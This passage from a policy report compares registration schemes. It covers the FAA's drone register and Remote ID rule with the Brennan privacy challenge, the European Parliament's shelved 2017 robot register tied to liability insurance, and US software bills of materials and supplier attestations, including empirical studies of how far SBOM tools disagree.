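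The problem with the register in 2017 was that the FAA lacked legal authority for it, which Congress could grant with a one-sentence provision. The court did not consider whether registration improved safety.

### Registrations and fines

The best available figures come from Spivak and Deeks for 2017, the appeals court ruling on Remote ID in *Brennan v. Dickson* (Pillard, 2022) for 2022, and Newsweek for 2024.

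| Date | All registrations | Hobby registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 836,577 | 764,830 |
| Mid-2022 | 865,505 | 538,172 |
| December 2024 | Over 1 million | No figure |

Total registrations hardly changed between 2017 and 2022, but hobby registrations fell by about 30 percent while other registrations more than quadrupled. Some hobbyists had presumably given up flying. Others may have kept flying and let their registration lapse after three years, or left the registry when the court vacated the rule and never returned.

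The share of hobbyists who have registered is hard to estimate. The FAA expected sales of 1.6 million hobby drones in 2015 and another 1.9 million in 2016, far more than the number of hobby registrations by May 2017. Many owners may have ignored the rule, but the forecasts may also have been too high, some of the drones may have been too light to need registering, and many will have broken or belonged to people who owned several.

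The FAA later forecast that the recreational fleet would grow from 1.69 million to 1.82 million drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*. That fleet is about three times the number of hobby registrations in 2022. But if one registration covers everything a hobbyist owns, an average of three drones per registrant would account for the whole fleet. The figures are therefore compatible with anything from poor to almost complete coverage, much as the figures for CB radios were.

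It is unclear how often, if ever, the FAA has fined someone only for failing to register. The one large penalty it mentioned in the 2015 rule was a proposed $1.9 million fine against SkyPan International for allegedly unauthorised commercial flights. The threat of prison for failing to register a toy drone was probably never very credible, and the FAA's emphasis on education suggests that the agency did not want to carry it out.

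### What a drone broadcasts

Remote ID is meant to identify a drone in flight, which a registration number inside the battery compartment cannot do. In 2016 Congress gave the FAA about two years to develop standards for identifying drones and their operators from a distance and then to issue suitable rules or guidance. In 2019 the FAA received an average of six reports a day of unauthorised drone flights. It proposed a rule at the end of that year, received about 53,000 comments and issued the final version in January 2021.

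The FAA calls Remote ID a "digital license plate". The drone broadcasts its serial number and other details from takeoff to shutdown. It uses unlicensed radio frequencies that ordinary phones can pick up, in practice Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone close enough can read the message with a suitable app. Tyler Brennan, the drone retailer who challenged the rule in court, calculated that the signal reaches about a mile. Pilots may not switch off the broadcast, and if it fails they must land as soon as practicable.

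Manufacturers have had to build Remote ID into new drones since 16 September 2022. The FAA calls these standard drones. People with older drones can attach a module that broadcasts slightly less information.

| Information | Standard drone | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's serial number | Yes | Yes |
| Drone's position, altitude and speed | Yes | Yes |
| Where the pilot is | Position of the controls throughout the flight | Takeoff point only |
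| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status, such as a low battery | Yes | No |

The third row matters most to a police officer. An officer can trace a standard drone to the person holding the controls, even if that person is moving. If the drone uses a module, the officer can find only the spot where it took off, and the pilot may have walked away from there. Pilots who use a module must keep the drone in sight, so they cannot have gone far.

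Drones without Remote ID may still fly in areas that the FAA has approved, but only within the pilot's sight. Hobby organisations, schools and universities can apply to have an area approved. Flights indoors or inside a netted enclosure are also exempt.

Owners of older drones had to buy and fit a module, so the FAA did not have to wait for people to replace those drones, as the FCC would have had to do with CB radios. Unmanned Airspace reports that most pilots had to comply from 16 September 2023, but those who could not had until 16 March 2024. The later date was more than seven years after Congress asked for the system.

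The FAA had also proposed an internet version, in which private companies would have stored identification messages from drone flights so that the FAA could look them up later. It consulted an industry group about the technical side in early 2020, then left this version out of the final rule. Local broadcasts are better in some ways, since they work where there is no mobile signal and don't create a central record of everyone's flights. But only someone near the drone can receive them, and once it has landed there is no record unless that person kept a copy. The FAA said in 2021 that it had no plans to collect or keep the broadcasts itself.

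### From a serial number to an owner

A member of the public who receives a Remote ID broadcast sees a serial number and some locations, but no name. To connect the number to a person, someone has to look it up in the register, where the owner must have entered it with their name and contact details. Remote ID therefore can't identify the owner of a drone that was never registered.

Under the rule, only the FAA can make this match. Pillard explains that the FAA may give the owner's details to the police when relevant to an FAA enforcement activity, but that the rule does not let officers search the register for their own purposes. To allow that, the FAA would first have to amend the published notice that governs the register's use and take public comments on the change. Even then, the register would identify the drone's owner, who may have lent the drone to someone else.

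In 2015, the FAA had planned a much more open register. It said that the police would have access to all the information in it, and that anyone could enter a registration number and see the owner's name and address. People could rarely read a number without picking up the drone, which would have limited the intrusion on owners' privacy. Once anyone within about a mile could read the number on a phone, the same policy would have let strangers find out where a pilot lived.

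An officer at the scene may not need the name, because the broadcast shows roughly where the pilot is standing and the officer can walk over and ask for proof of registration. Remote ID is in this respect more useful than a car's number plate, which does not show where to find a driver who has left the car. It is also more intrusive, which was the basis of Brennan's lawsuit.

### The privacy challenge

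Brennan, an Air Force pilot and drone enthusiast who owns the shop RaceDayQuads, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the whole rule. His main argument was that constant location tracking without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. He accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for real safety and security concerns, but said this rule would let the police follow people cheaply and without a judge's supervision. He also pointed out that someone might fly a drone low in a private garden, hidden from view by trees and fences.

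The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. Pillard saw little that was private about flying a drone outdoors, where anyone nearby can see it, so she concluded that pilots generally cannot expect to keep their drones' location secret. Because Brennan challenged the whole rule, he had to show more than that the police could misuse it in some cases.

The ruling contrasts Remote ID with two kinds of tracking that the Supreme Court had found to be searches. In one case, the government had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone, and in the other it had followed a car for 28 days with a hidden GPS device. Drone flights reveal far less about someone's life. The FAA surveyed more than 15,400 drone operators and found that recreational pilots made an average of seven flights a month, totaling about 94 minutes.

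Pillard's reasoning also relied on limits in the rule. The signal is local, the FAA does not plan to store it, and only the FAA can match it to a name. Brennan's claim would have been stronger against the internet version, with its stored logs. The court expressly left room for someone to sue over a particular use of Remote ID, such as prolonged tracking of one pilot. Keeping the broadcasts or giving every police force access to the register would make the system more useful to investigators, but it would also remove some of the limits that helped the government win.

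Brennan's other complaints were about procedure, including the FAA's private discussions with the industry group. None of them succeeded.

### Whether police can read the signal

Local police are often the first to respond to an unauthorised drone, and one of their biggest difficulties is finding the operator, according to GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety*. Remote ID could help, but only if the officer has a receiver or an app, knows that the system exists, and understands what the FAA can do with a serial number.

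The 2024 GAO audit found that police lacked much of what they needed to use Remote ID. Some agencies knew little about it, and organisations representing police forces told GAO that the FAA had not explained how their members could use it. The FAA had few resources for helping them, and some forces lacked the equipment or money to receive the signals. These gaps remained several months after the FAA's extended deadline for drone owners to buy and fit Remote ID modules.

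GAO recommended that the FAA produce guidance for police and set a timetable for releasing its own software for locating drones. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set a similar timetable for the Remote ID app it was developing. StateScoop's *For unauthorized drone investigations, law enforcement needs help with ‘remote ID’* reports that GAO also asked the FAA to find a way to provide live drone data over a network. Both agencies agreed with the recommendations. Providing live data over a network would bring back part of what the FAA dropped in 2021, and perhaps some of the privacy problems too.

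Police also had to worry that detecting drones might itself break the law. The Wiretap Act protects the contents of communications, and the Pen-Trap Statute restricts the collection of information about them, such as who is contacting whom. In an advisory, the Justice Department and other federal agencies had warned that some drone-detection systems might come under these laws, depending on what they captured or recorded. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* describes such laws as a general limit on what police could do about drones.

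On 24 November 2026, the Justice Department largely settled whether federal law allows police to receive Remote ID broadcasts. Its legal opinion concluded that receiving publicly accessible identification broadcasts generally does not violate the Wiretap Act, according to IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026). It also found that detecting drones by radar, camera, infrared or sound generally does not violate the Act. The opinion came more than three years after most pilots had to start broadcasting. A cautious police force could reasonably have held back until then, though it is odd that police needed reassurance about reading a signal that the government requires drones to send to everyone nearby.

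Despite the opinion, state eavesdropping laws may still apply to state and local officers, and equipment that picks up the contents of other drone communications can still break federal law. The opinion also gives police no new power to bring a drone down. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* that a force needs money, accreditation, suitable policies and one of the scarce places at an FBI training centre to do that. Charles Werner, director of the nonprofit DroneResponders, told Wilkinson that the opinion was a good first step. Werner expects it to help police gather figures on drone activity, which they have lacked when asking for more funding.

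Federal attention has moved towards drones that pose a threat. In November 2026 the Department of Transportation announced a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy equipment to detect, track, disable or take over unauthorised drones. In the same announcement, the department put the number of registered drones at more than a million, a figure that was by then almost two years old. Registration counts don't measure how many drones broadcast properly in flight, which would now be more useful to know. Comparing the drones that radar or cameras detect in an area with the broadcasts received there could provide an estimate.

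### Beginners and reckless fliers

The most obvious objection to the register is that people who intend to fly recklessly will not join it, and many people told the FAA so in 2015. Most commenters who addressed whether registration would encourage responsible flying thought it would not, arguing that it would help only in the rare cases when someone recovered a registered drone after an incident. One commenter compared the plan to the CB radio licence, which had proved too costly to enforce. The police department in Arlington, Texas, said local forces had neither the capacity nor the authority to enforce the FAA's drone rules.

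The FAA replied that tracing people was only part of the purpose. Registration also let it teach new owners the rules before they flew. Owners had to review a summary of safety guidelines to finish registering, and the FAA planned to email them reminders. It said its safety system depended largely on voluntary compliance.

Registration can teach careless beginners about safety. Someone who gets a drone as a present may not know that flying it near an airport or a wildfire is dangerous, and would probably stop if told. Such people may well have caused a large share of the incidents that alarmed the FAA in 2015. But owners who never hear that they must register will miss the safety lesson too, and they are likely to be among those who need it most. Commenters suggested other ways to reach them, such as putting a leaflet in every box or making online shoppers visit a page of safety rules before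 paying. A leaflet would reach every buyer of a new drone without a registry.

The FAA also had little evidence of how much registration would improve air safety. It estimated the rule's benefits at $327 million, all of it money that owners and the government would save by using a website instead of the paper register. It did not quantify avoided accidents.

Remote ID answers part of the objection. People nearby can now read a drone's number in flight, so the police no longer have to wait for a crash to identify it. The FAA also argued that the broadcasts would help it tell compliant pilots from those who might pose a risk. If most drones over a stadium identify themselves, the police can concentrate on the one that doesn't. Hadfield and her co-authors made a similar case for registering AI models. For drones, this approach works only if the police can detect a drone that isn't broadcasting,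 such as by radar or camera, and only if such drones are fairly rare. If half of the harmless hobbyists in a city have not fitted their modules, a missing broadcast gives the police little reason to suspect a drone.

A drone that doesn't broadcast Remote ID also gives the police no serial number or pilot's location, so they have to find the operator by other means. The duty to register can still help prosecutors afterwards. Torphy and Hardee describe a Pennsylvania man who dropped explosives from an unregistered drone to terrorise his former girlfriend. In September 2020 he was sentenced to five years in prison for that and for unlawfully possessing firearms and explosives. His failure to register the drone was part of the case against him, although the register could not have led anyone to him.

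## The European Parliament's proposed register of robots

The European Parliament's proposed register of robots was never built, unlike the CB and drone registers, which both collected many names, at least for a time. In February 2017 the Parliament asked the European Commission to propose new laws on robots, including an EU-wide register of the more advanced ones. The Commission rejected part of the request and postponed much of the rest.

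The Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February, was a request of this kind. It passed by a large majority, though sources differ on the count. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while a summary on the Parliament's website, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

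The request came from a working group that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up in January 2015. The group met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016, according to Mańko's *New laws needed for robots* (2017), a note from the Parliament's research service. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, drafted the text and defended it in debate.

### What the Parliament asked for

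The Parliament wanted a common definition of a "smart robot". Such a robot would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, and would adapt its behaviour to those surroundings. It would have at least a minor physical body and would not be biologically alive. The main text made the ability to learn from experience optional, but the annex listed it without calling it optional. The body requirement excluded pure software, so most of today's AI agents would not have had to register.

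The register was to be "comprehensive" and cover the whole EU market, but only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots". The Commission would decide which categories to include. It would also investigate whether a new EU agency for robotics and AI should run the register. Mańko's note to the public stated that the agency would run it, which was more definite than anything the Parliament had agreed.

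According to the annex, the register was meant to make robots traceable and to help carry out the Parliament's other recommendations. The Parliament did not say whether the maker, the owner or the user would have to register a robot, how the number would be attached to it, who would update the entry after a sale, or what would happen to someone who used an unregistered robot. Some of these omissions are normal for a request, since the Commission would have filled in the details, but the Parliament had settled very few of the parts that a working registry needs.

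### Why liability seemed to need a register

Someone injured by a robot has to find a person to hold responsible. This is fairly easy if the robot had a manufacturing defect or its operator was careless. The Parliament worried that a robot that learns might do harm nobody could have foreseen, even if its maker had built it properly and its owner had used it sensibly. The EU's 1985 product liability law helped only victims who could prove the damage, a defect and the link between the two.

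The Parliament asked the Commission to consider a scheme modelled on car insurance. The producers or owners of some robots would have to insure them, and a fund would compensate victims when a robot was uninsured. Car insurance covers the mistakes of drivers, but robot insurance would have to cover everyone who might share responsibility, including the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner and the user. Those who paid into a fund, or jointly bought insurance, might get limited liability in return.

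Each robot would then have its own number in the register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the fund behind it, the names and roles of the people who had paid in, and the limit on compensation for damaged property. If a delivery robot broke a shop window, the shopkeeper could use the number to find out where to claim and how much the fund would pay, without first working out whether the fault lay in the sensors, the software or the owner's instructions.

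The Parliament left open whether to set up one fund for all smart robots or a separate fund for each category. If there were separate funds, each with its own contributors and limits, the shopkeeper would need the register to find out which one applied. The shopkeeper could claim from a single fund without the register, which would then mainly help the people running the fund check which owners and makers had paid.

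Compulsory insurance could also have given the register a checkpoint that did not depend on the police, which the CB and drone registers lacked. If insurers had refused to cover unregistered robots, owners would have had a strong reason to register them, as car owners do. The Parliament did not spell this out, although it made the comparison with cars several times.

The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider whether, "in the long run", the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Companies already have a similar legal status, which lets them own money and be sued. An electronic person would have needed a register entry even more than an insured robot would, because a court would have to know exactly which machine it was dealing with and what money was available to cover the damage. But this was only one of several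 options for study, and the Parliament said that for now a human had to be responsible.

### From the draft to the final text

Delvaux's first version, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), went further on almost every point.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Register | For advanced robots, with the Commission to set criteria | The same, but only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories" |
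| Agency | The EU should create one, and it should run the register | The Commission should consider creating one, and it could run the register |
| Liability | Strict liability as the rule, so victims need not prove fault | The Commission should study strict liability and an alternative based on who could have reduced the risk |
| Electronic persons | An option, with "specific rights and obligations" | An option "in the long run", with no mention of rights |
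| Company reports | Firms must disclose how many smart robots they use | Dropped |
| Cost to the EU | None | Some, if the EU creates an agency |

Oddly, the draft claimed that the plan would cost the EU nothing, even though it also called for an agency with "a proper budget" and expert staff.

The disclosure rule would have produced a second count of robots, by company. Firms would also have had to report how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots in place of people, and how much of their revenue came from robots and AI. The rule had more to do with taxing automation than with tracing accidents, and the Legal Affairs Committee removed it.

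Some members thought the whole project was premature. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a compilation of 132 proposed changes, includes several from Therese Comodini Cachia, Michał Boni and Tadeusz Zwiefka. The final text calls for a flexible definition of robots that would not hinder innovation, as they wanted, but omits their statement that researchers and innovators thought it might be too early for a liability framework. The draft had asked whether the law should treat robots as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. Notis Marias proposed deleting natural persons and animals, and the Parliament later dropped the entire list.

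The committee had settled the wording on the register by 27 January 2017, when it tabled the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists a separate vote on part of the register paragraph, so some members probably wanted to cut that part. The full Parliament kept the committee's wording.

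### The Commission's reply

In the debate the day before the vote, Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had given some idea of the Commission's position. He told members that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. He agreed that it was hard to tell who was liable when a complex digital system failed, but he wanted to gather experience from testing before designing new rules.

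The Commission's formal reply, which the law firm Covington & Burling summarised in the National Law Review, followed on 16 May 2017. The Commission thought a robotics agency unnecessary and proposed a high-level advisory body instead. The Commission would study the Parliament's criteria for smart robots and then decide whether the law needed such definitions. It was already evaluating the existing laws on product liability and machinery, and it would assess whether liability could depend on who created or managed a risk. It also planned to spend more on robotics research.

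Covington's summary does not mention a decision on the register, but the Commission's reply provided little basis for creating a register. The Commission was supposed to define smart robots, sort them into categories and choose which categories had to register. It had not committed to defining smart robots, and it had refused to create the agency that might have run the register.

### Cost, personhood and the problem of definition

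EUnited Robotics, an association of robot manufacturers, objected that compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a complicated registration system would impose "huge costs and enormous bureaucracy" on small and medium-sized firms that make or use robots, according to The Robot Report. It also saw no need for the scheme, because it did not expect robots in the next ten to fifteen years to be so autonomous that no human or company could be held responsible for them.

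The complaint about cost is plausible for insurance and the fund, but weaker for the register alone. A robot register could have been about as cheap as the FAA's $5 online register if the maker filled in one form at sale, but it would have been much more expensive if firms had to revise the entry after every resale or software update. The Parliament had not said which it wanted, so neither side could estimate the burden with any confidence.

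The idea of electronic persons drew separate criticism. A study for the European Parliament on the draft report recommended that Parliament resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction". Kaja Kallas, who wrote the industry committee's opinion, argued in the February debate that people could not be active, empowered users of robots if the law shifted all responsibility onto robots or their manufacturers. Delvaux replied to such criticism that robots are not human beings and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such.

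None of this was a reason to reject the register, since machines can be registered without being treated as legal persons, as cars are. But the Parliament had put its most detailed description of the register in the same list of options as electronic persons, and this association probably hurt the register's chances.

The definition of a robot was a more serious problem. Robolaw, an EU-funded research project whose reports influenced the resolution, studied driverless vehicles, robotic prostheses, surgical robots and robot companions, and then picked out five features for classifying them, without trying to agree on what a robot is. The Parliament's criteria were broad enough that an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner arguably met all the compulsory ones, since it has sensors and a body and changes course to avoid obstacles. Few people would want to register their vacuum cleaners, so the Commission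 would have had to find a way to exclude them while still covering, say, a care robot that lifts patients.

Boni instead called in the debate for the possibility of registering and monitoring all artificial intelligence, although he also said that this was not the time for strong regulation. His version would have covered software without a body, so it would have faced the problem of copies, which a register of physical machines could mostly avoid.

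Supporters of the resolution argued that common rules would help the industry. In the explanatory statement to its report, the Legal Affairs Committee said that EU countries were developing different laws on robots, which would hinder a technology that crosses borders. The Parliament also wanted any robot tested and approved in one EU country to be allowed on the market in all the others. Robohub's opinion article *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* defended the proposed agency by comparison with aviation, where people trust aircraft partly because of strict safety certification and thorough accident investigations.

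These arguments support common safety standards, and perhaps an agency, but they do not show that anyone needed a list of individual robots. A drone's owner may be a mile away, but a surgical robot is in a hospital and a care robot is usually in the home of someone who knows where it came from. A maker's name and serial number on the casing would often be enough to start a claim. The Parliament also proposed that advanced robots carry a "black box" to record what they did and why, and that investigators have access to the source code after an accident. Those measures would help more than a register in establishing what went wrong. The register would have been most useful for machines that move in public without their owners, such as delivery robots, and a proposal limited to them would have been easier to define and defend. The Parliament did make a narrower request for drones, asking the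 Commission to look into compulsory identification and real-time tracking.

### What happened to the idea

The register seems to have lapsed without anyone formally rejecting it. It also lost one of its purposes, which was to let courts look up what a robot owned. They would need to do this only if a robot could be a legal person with its own money. The Commission's expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, and the Parliament came to the same view about AI systems in its liability resolution of October 2020.

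The EU's later AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but it is at most loosely related to the 2017 plan. Each entry describes a system, which may have thousands of identical copies, so the shopkeeper with the broken window could not use the database to find out whose robot did the damage.

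## Software bills of materials and supplier attestations

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Most programs contain a lot of code that their makers took from elsewhere, and buyers usually cannot see what it is. From 2021, the US government promoted SBOMs to address this. It also required its software suppliers to sign a statement about how they develop their products, but dropped that requirement in January 2026. Federal agencies had to collect the signed statements, but each agency could decide whether to ask for SBOMs.

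No central office keeps software bills of materials (SBOMs). Each software producer makes its own and gives it to customers who ask, so there are thousands of small lists rather than one register. SBOMs still need most of what a car registry needs, including clear identifiers and someone to read the lists.

### A worked example

Suppose that a hospital buys an appointment-booking program called ClinicBook, which has three components. (All the names are invented.) Its SBOM might contain these entries:

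| Component | Version | Producer | Identifier | Licence | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| formgarden | 2.1.0 | Alder Software | pkg:npm/formgarden@2.1.0 | MIT | ClinicBook |
| calendrine | 5.0.3 | Unknown | pkg:npm/calendrine@5.0.3 | MIT | ClinicBook |
| packlight | 1.4.2 | Packlight Project | pkg:npm/packlight@1.4.2 | Apache-2.0 | formgarden |

The columns follow *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with 17 other organisations. The guidance has two more fields for each component: a hash, which is a short code calculated from the component's file, and the method of calculating it. Changing the file changes the hash, so the hash ties the entry to one exact file. Nine further fields describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, when and with which tool.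 The total is 17 fields, up from seven in the 2021 version.

Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in packlight, and its producer fixes it in version 1.4.5. The hospital bought ClinicBook, so its security staff have probably never heard of packlight. But they can search their SBOMs for packlight's identifier and find the old version inside formgarden, which is a component of ClinicBook. They can then ask ClinicBook's maker for an update, and perhaps take the program offline until it arrives. The maker might instead explain in a security advisory that ClinicBook never uses the faulty part of packlight, in which case the hospital may not need to do either.

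CISA also wants buyers to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect them if their SBOMs do not list the component. This is much more demanding than finding a component, because the hospital needs only one correct entry to find packlight but a complete list to rule it out.

### Where matching breaks down

The hospital's search works only if the SBOM and the flaw report describe packlight the same way. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used SBOM generators (Syft, Trivy and cdxgen) on 3,326 open-source projects. The tools often described the same component differently.

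The tools sometimes listed the same package under different names. The developers of one project used the package @hot-loader/react-dom but gave it the shorter name react-dom, which belongs to a different package. Syft listed the real name, while the other two tools listed the short one. A buyer looking for a flaw in either package could therefore miss it or raise a false alarm, depending on which tool the supplier had used.

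The tools also recorded versions differently. For one component at version 0.1.3, Trivy gave that number, Syft gave the web address of the download, and cdxgen gave a 40-character code identifying a snapshot of the source code. If a security notice covered all versions before 0.2, a simple search would find only Trivy's entry.

SBOMs can omit nested components. GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, generates SBOMs for the projects it hosts. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found that when a component has no version, GitHub omits everything inside it. If ClinicBook's SBOM gave no version for formgarden, packlight would be missing from the list. In Python and Java projects, around a fifth of the listed components had no version. Nesting is also very common. The average JavaScript project had 1,143 components, more than a thousand of them nested inside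 others.

Some code never gets an SBOM entry because a developer copied it in by hand. CISA asks for such code to have its own entry, but most tools look for components that developers have declared. The cdxgen tool also guesses from file names, and marks these guesses as unreliable. It sometimes lists a scrap of text as a component, such as "for@license" in one case. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, argues that AI coding assistants are making the problem worse, since they routinely add code and components that never reach an SBOM.

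### What federal suppliers had to do

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many federal agencies used. President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity required the Commerce Department to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM, according to Covington & Burling, and one of the department's agencies did so that July. The publication set out what an SBOM should contain but did not require suppliers to produce one. An SBOM would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers tampered with the company's own product rather than a third-party component.

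The compulsory part came in September 2022, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producers of their software. This was a signed statement, made without an outside check, that the company followed secure development practices published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the rule covered nearly all software, including operating systems, cloud services and products that contain software. Agencies also had to make an inventory of covered software, and could ask for SBOMs.

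A second memorandum, M-23-16, clarified that the producer of the finished product had to sign the attestation. If a federal agency had bought ClinicBook, its maker would have had to sign, but the makers of formgarden, calendrine and packlight would not. If a producer could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the product. The CB licence had no such checkpoint at the point of sale. In March 2024, OMB and CISA released a common form that let a company make one statement for the whole government, and CISA had an online repository for the forms.

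The memoranda let each agency decide whether to require SBOMs, but some researchers have described the policy as stricter than that. Bhuiyan and colleagues write that the 2021 order mandated SBOMs in federal procurement, and *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) states that any company wanting to work with the federal government needs to produce them.

In 2025, the Trump administration cancelled a later Biden order's requirements to develop the attestation system further, but it left the basic duty to attest in place until January 2026.

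### How far SBOM tools disagree

The largest recent comparison of SBOM tools is by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*. In October 2024 they ran six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects written mainly in C or C++, Java or Python. They measured agreement between each pair of tools as the number of matching components divided by the length of the longer list. Average agreement was about 8 percent for C and C++, 10 percent for Python and 13 percent for Java. The best pair, Syft and cdxgen, agreed on 64 percent of components in Java projects.

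These averages include ScanCode, which performed very badly. In a separate test on 100 projects, half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself, and the other half listed only ScanCode. But excluding every pair that includes ScanCode raises the averages to only about 10 to 16 percent.

The researchers repeated the exercise a year later with newer versions of the tools, and average agreement was between 7 and 9 percent. On average, only about half the components matched between a tool's new list and its list from the year before. A buyer who compares this year's SBOM with last year's might therefore see hundreds of differences even if the program has hardly changed.

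Agreement between tools does not show which list is right, so Wang and colleagues also checked 100 Python projects by hand and identified 660 components. GitHub's tool found the most, 59 percent, but produced valid SBOMs for only 36 of the projects. Four others found between 12 and 43 percent, and ScanCode found none. Part of the problem was in the projects themselves. Developers had not recorded a version for about three quarters of the components, so no tool could have copied one from the project.

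Some of the disagreement is also deliberate. When Prado and colleagues compared the tools with files that record exactly which components a project installs, cdxgen listed 99 percent of the components in JavaScript projects, Syft 44 percent and Trivy 33 percent. Syft and Trivy scored low largely because they leave out many components that developers use only for building and testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components that the program needs to run and none of the 4,930 for development. The hospital might reasonably prefer that shorter list, although attackers have also targeted development components. In Rust projects, where this difference mattered less, the three tools listed between 84 and 100 percent of the components.

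The low agreement figures are therefore not error rates. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) points out that there is no agreed baseline for which components an SBOM should include. Still, the hospital may not be able to tell from ClinicBook's SBOM what its maker chose to leave out. The worst case, an SBOM with no components at all, is easier to spot. Syft and Trivy produce one when a project does not have a file recording its exact components.

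GitHub's automatic SBOMs give some idea of how complete widely available lists are. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 10,000 of them, from popular projects in ten programming languages, and none met the US government's 2021 minimum requirements. Every SBOM failed because GitHub never names a component's supplier, but the hospital could find packlight without the supplier's name. Missing versions are more serious. In 99 percent of Swift projects, the SBOM gave a version for every component the project uses directly, but only 30 percent of Python projects had SBOMs that did so.

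The projects in these three studies are open source, and companies may prepare better SBOMs for paying customers. But studies of finished applications have found problems too. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 ready-to-run software packages on Docker Hub. About half contained something installed by hand, and leading SBOM tools missed between 30 and 70 percent of those items. It also cites a study in which researchers ran nine scanners on the same application. One reported 17 components with known flaws, and another reported 332.

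CISA is more optimistic. It dropped a 2021 request that buyers tolerate mistakes, reasoning that technology has improved enough for them to expect accurate SBOMs. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, which showed no significant improvement in agreement from 2024 to 2025.

### Whether anyone reads SBOMs

Even an accurate SBOM improves security only if somebody checks it against known flaws. Data on how many organisations favour SBOMs is easier to find than data on how many use them. A Linux Foundation survey cited by Wang and colleagues found that 90 percent of 341 organisations were adopting SBOMs or planning to, but that figure may include companies that produce SBOMs for their customers and never open the ones from their suppliers.

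*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) examined which security tasks software organisations carry out. Producing SBOMs and producing attestations were among the least common, and its interviews suggested that reading them was "not yet happening". It also cites an earlier study, with 17 interviewees and 65 survey respondents in 15 countries, that found little use of SBOMs by recipients. These samples are too small to reliably estimate the share of recipients who read SBOMs, but they suggest it was low.

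There are practical reasons for this. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* strongly favours SBOMs but concedes that customers who receive them don't know what to do with them. At a government meeting in July 2025, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants complained that an SBOM typically covers one component rather than the whole system. One participant had asked a supplier for its source code to generate an SBOM independently. That is a sensible way to check a supplier's list, but few buyers have the skill or bargaining power to do it, and those who do have less need for the list.

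Another participant had found SBOMs useful because they removed the need to analyse all the source code of each new version. Large, well-staffed organisations may benefit a good deal from SBOMs even if most recipients file them away, but other organisations barely use them.

### The repeal of compulsory attestation

OMB rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026. Its *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05, 2026) called the attestation policy "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real spending on security, stopped agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware.

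Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, and now their hardware too. They may still ask suppliers for the common form, and their contracts may require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, that SBOM should cover the software that is actually running, not a test version. The repeal mainly made attestations optional, as SBOMs already were and still are.

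Some in the software industry defended the attestation policy. SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, said it had not found the form especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and only had to say so. The group's main complaint had been that the form covered too few of NIST's recommended practices. It also valued having one form for the whole government. If each agency now writes its own, suppliers will have to spend time on paperwork they could have spent on security, and agencies will need scarce experts to design their requirements.

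*OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a shift from uniform rules for government suppliers to a separate approach at each agency. But *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) mentions that the old attestation duty had also created some uncertainty for suppliers.

OMB was right that the policy was unproven. The common form existed for less than two years before the repeal, which is very little time to show an effect on security. OMB's view that suppliers cared more about compliance than security also has some support, since people interviewed for *Establishing a Baseline* may have seen attestations and SBOMs as boxes to tick. The complaint about burden is weaker. OMB objected to "software accounting", but that phrase describes SBOMs much better than a signed form, and no government-wide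 rule required suppliers to provide SBOMs. OMB could also have dealt with hardware by adding a requirement for it.

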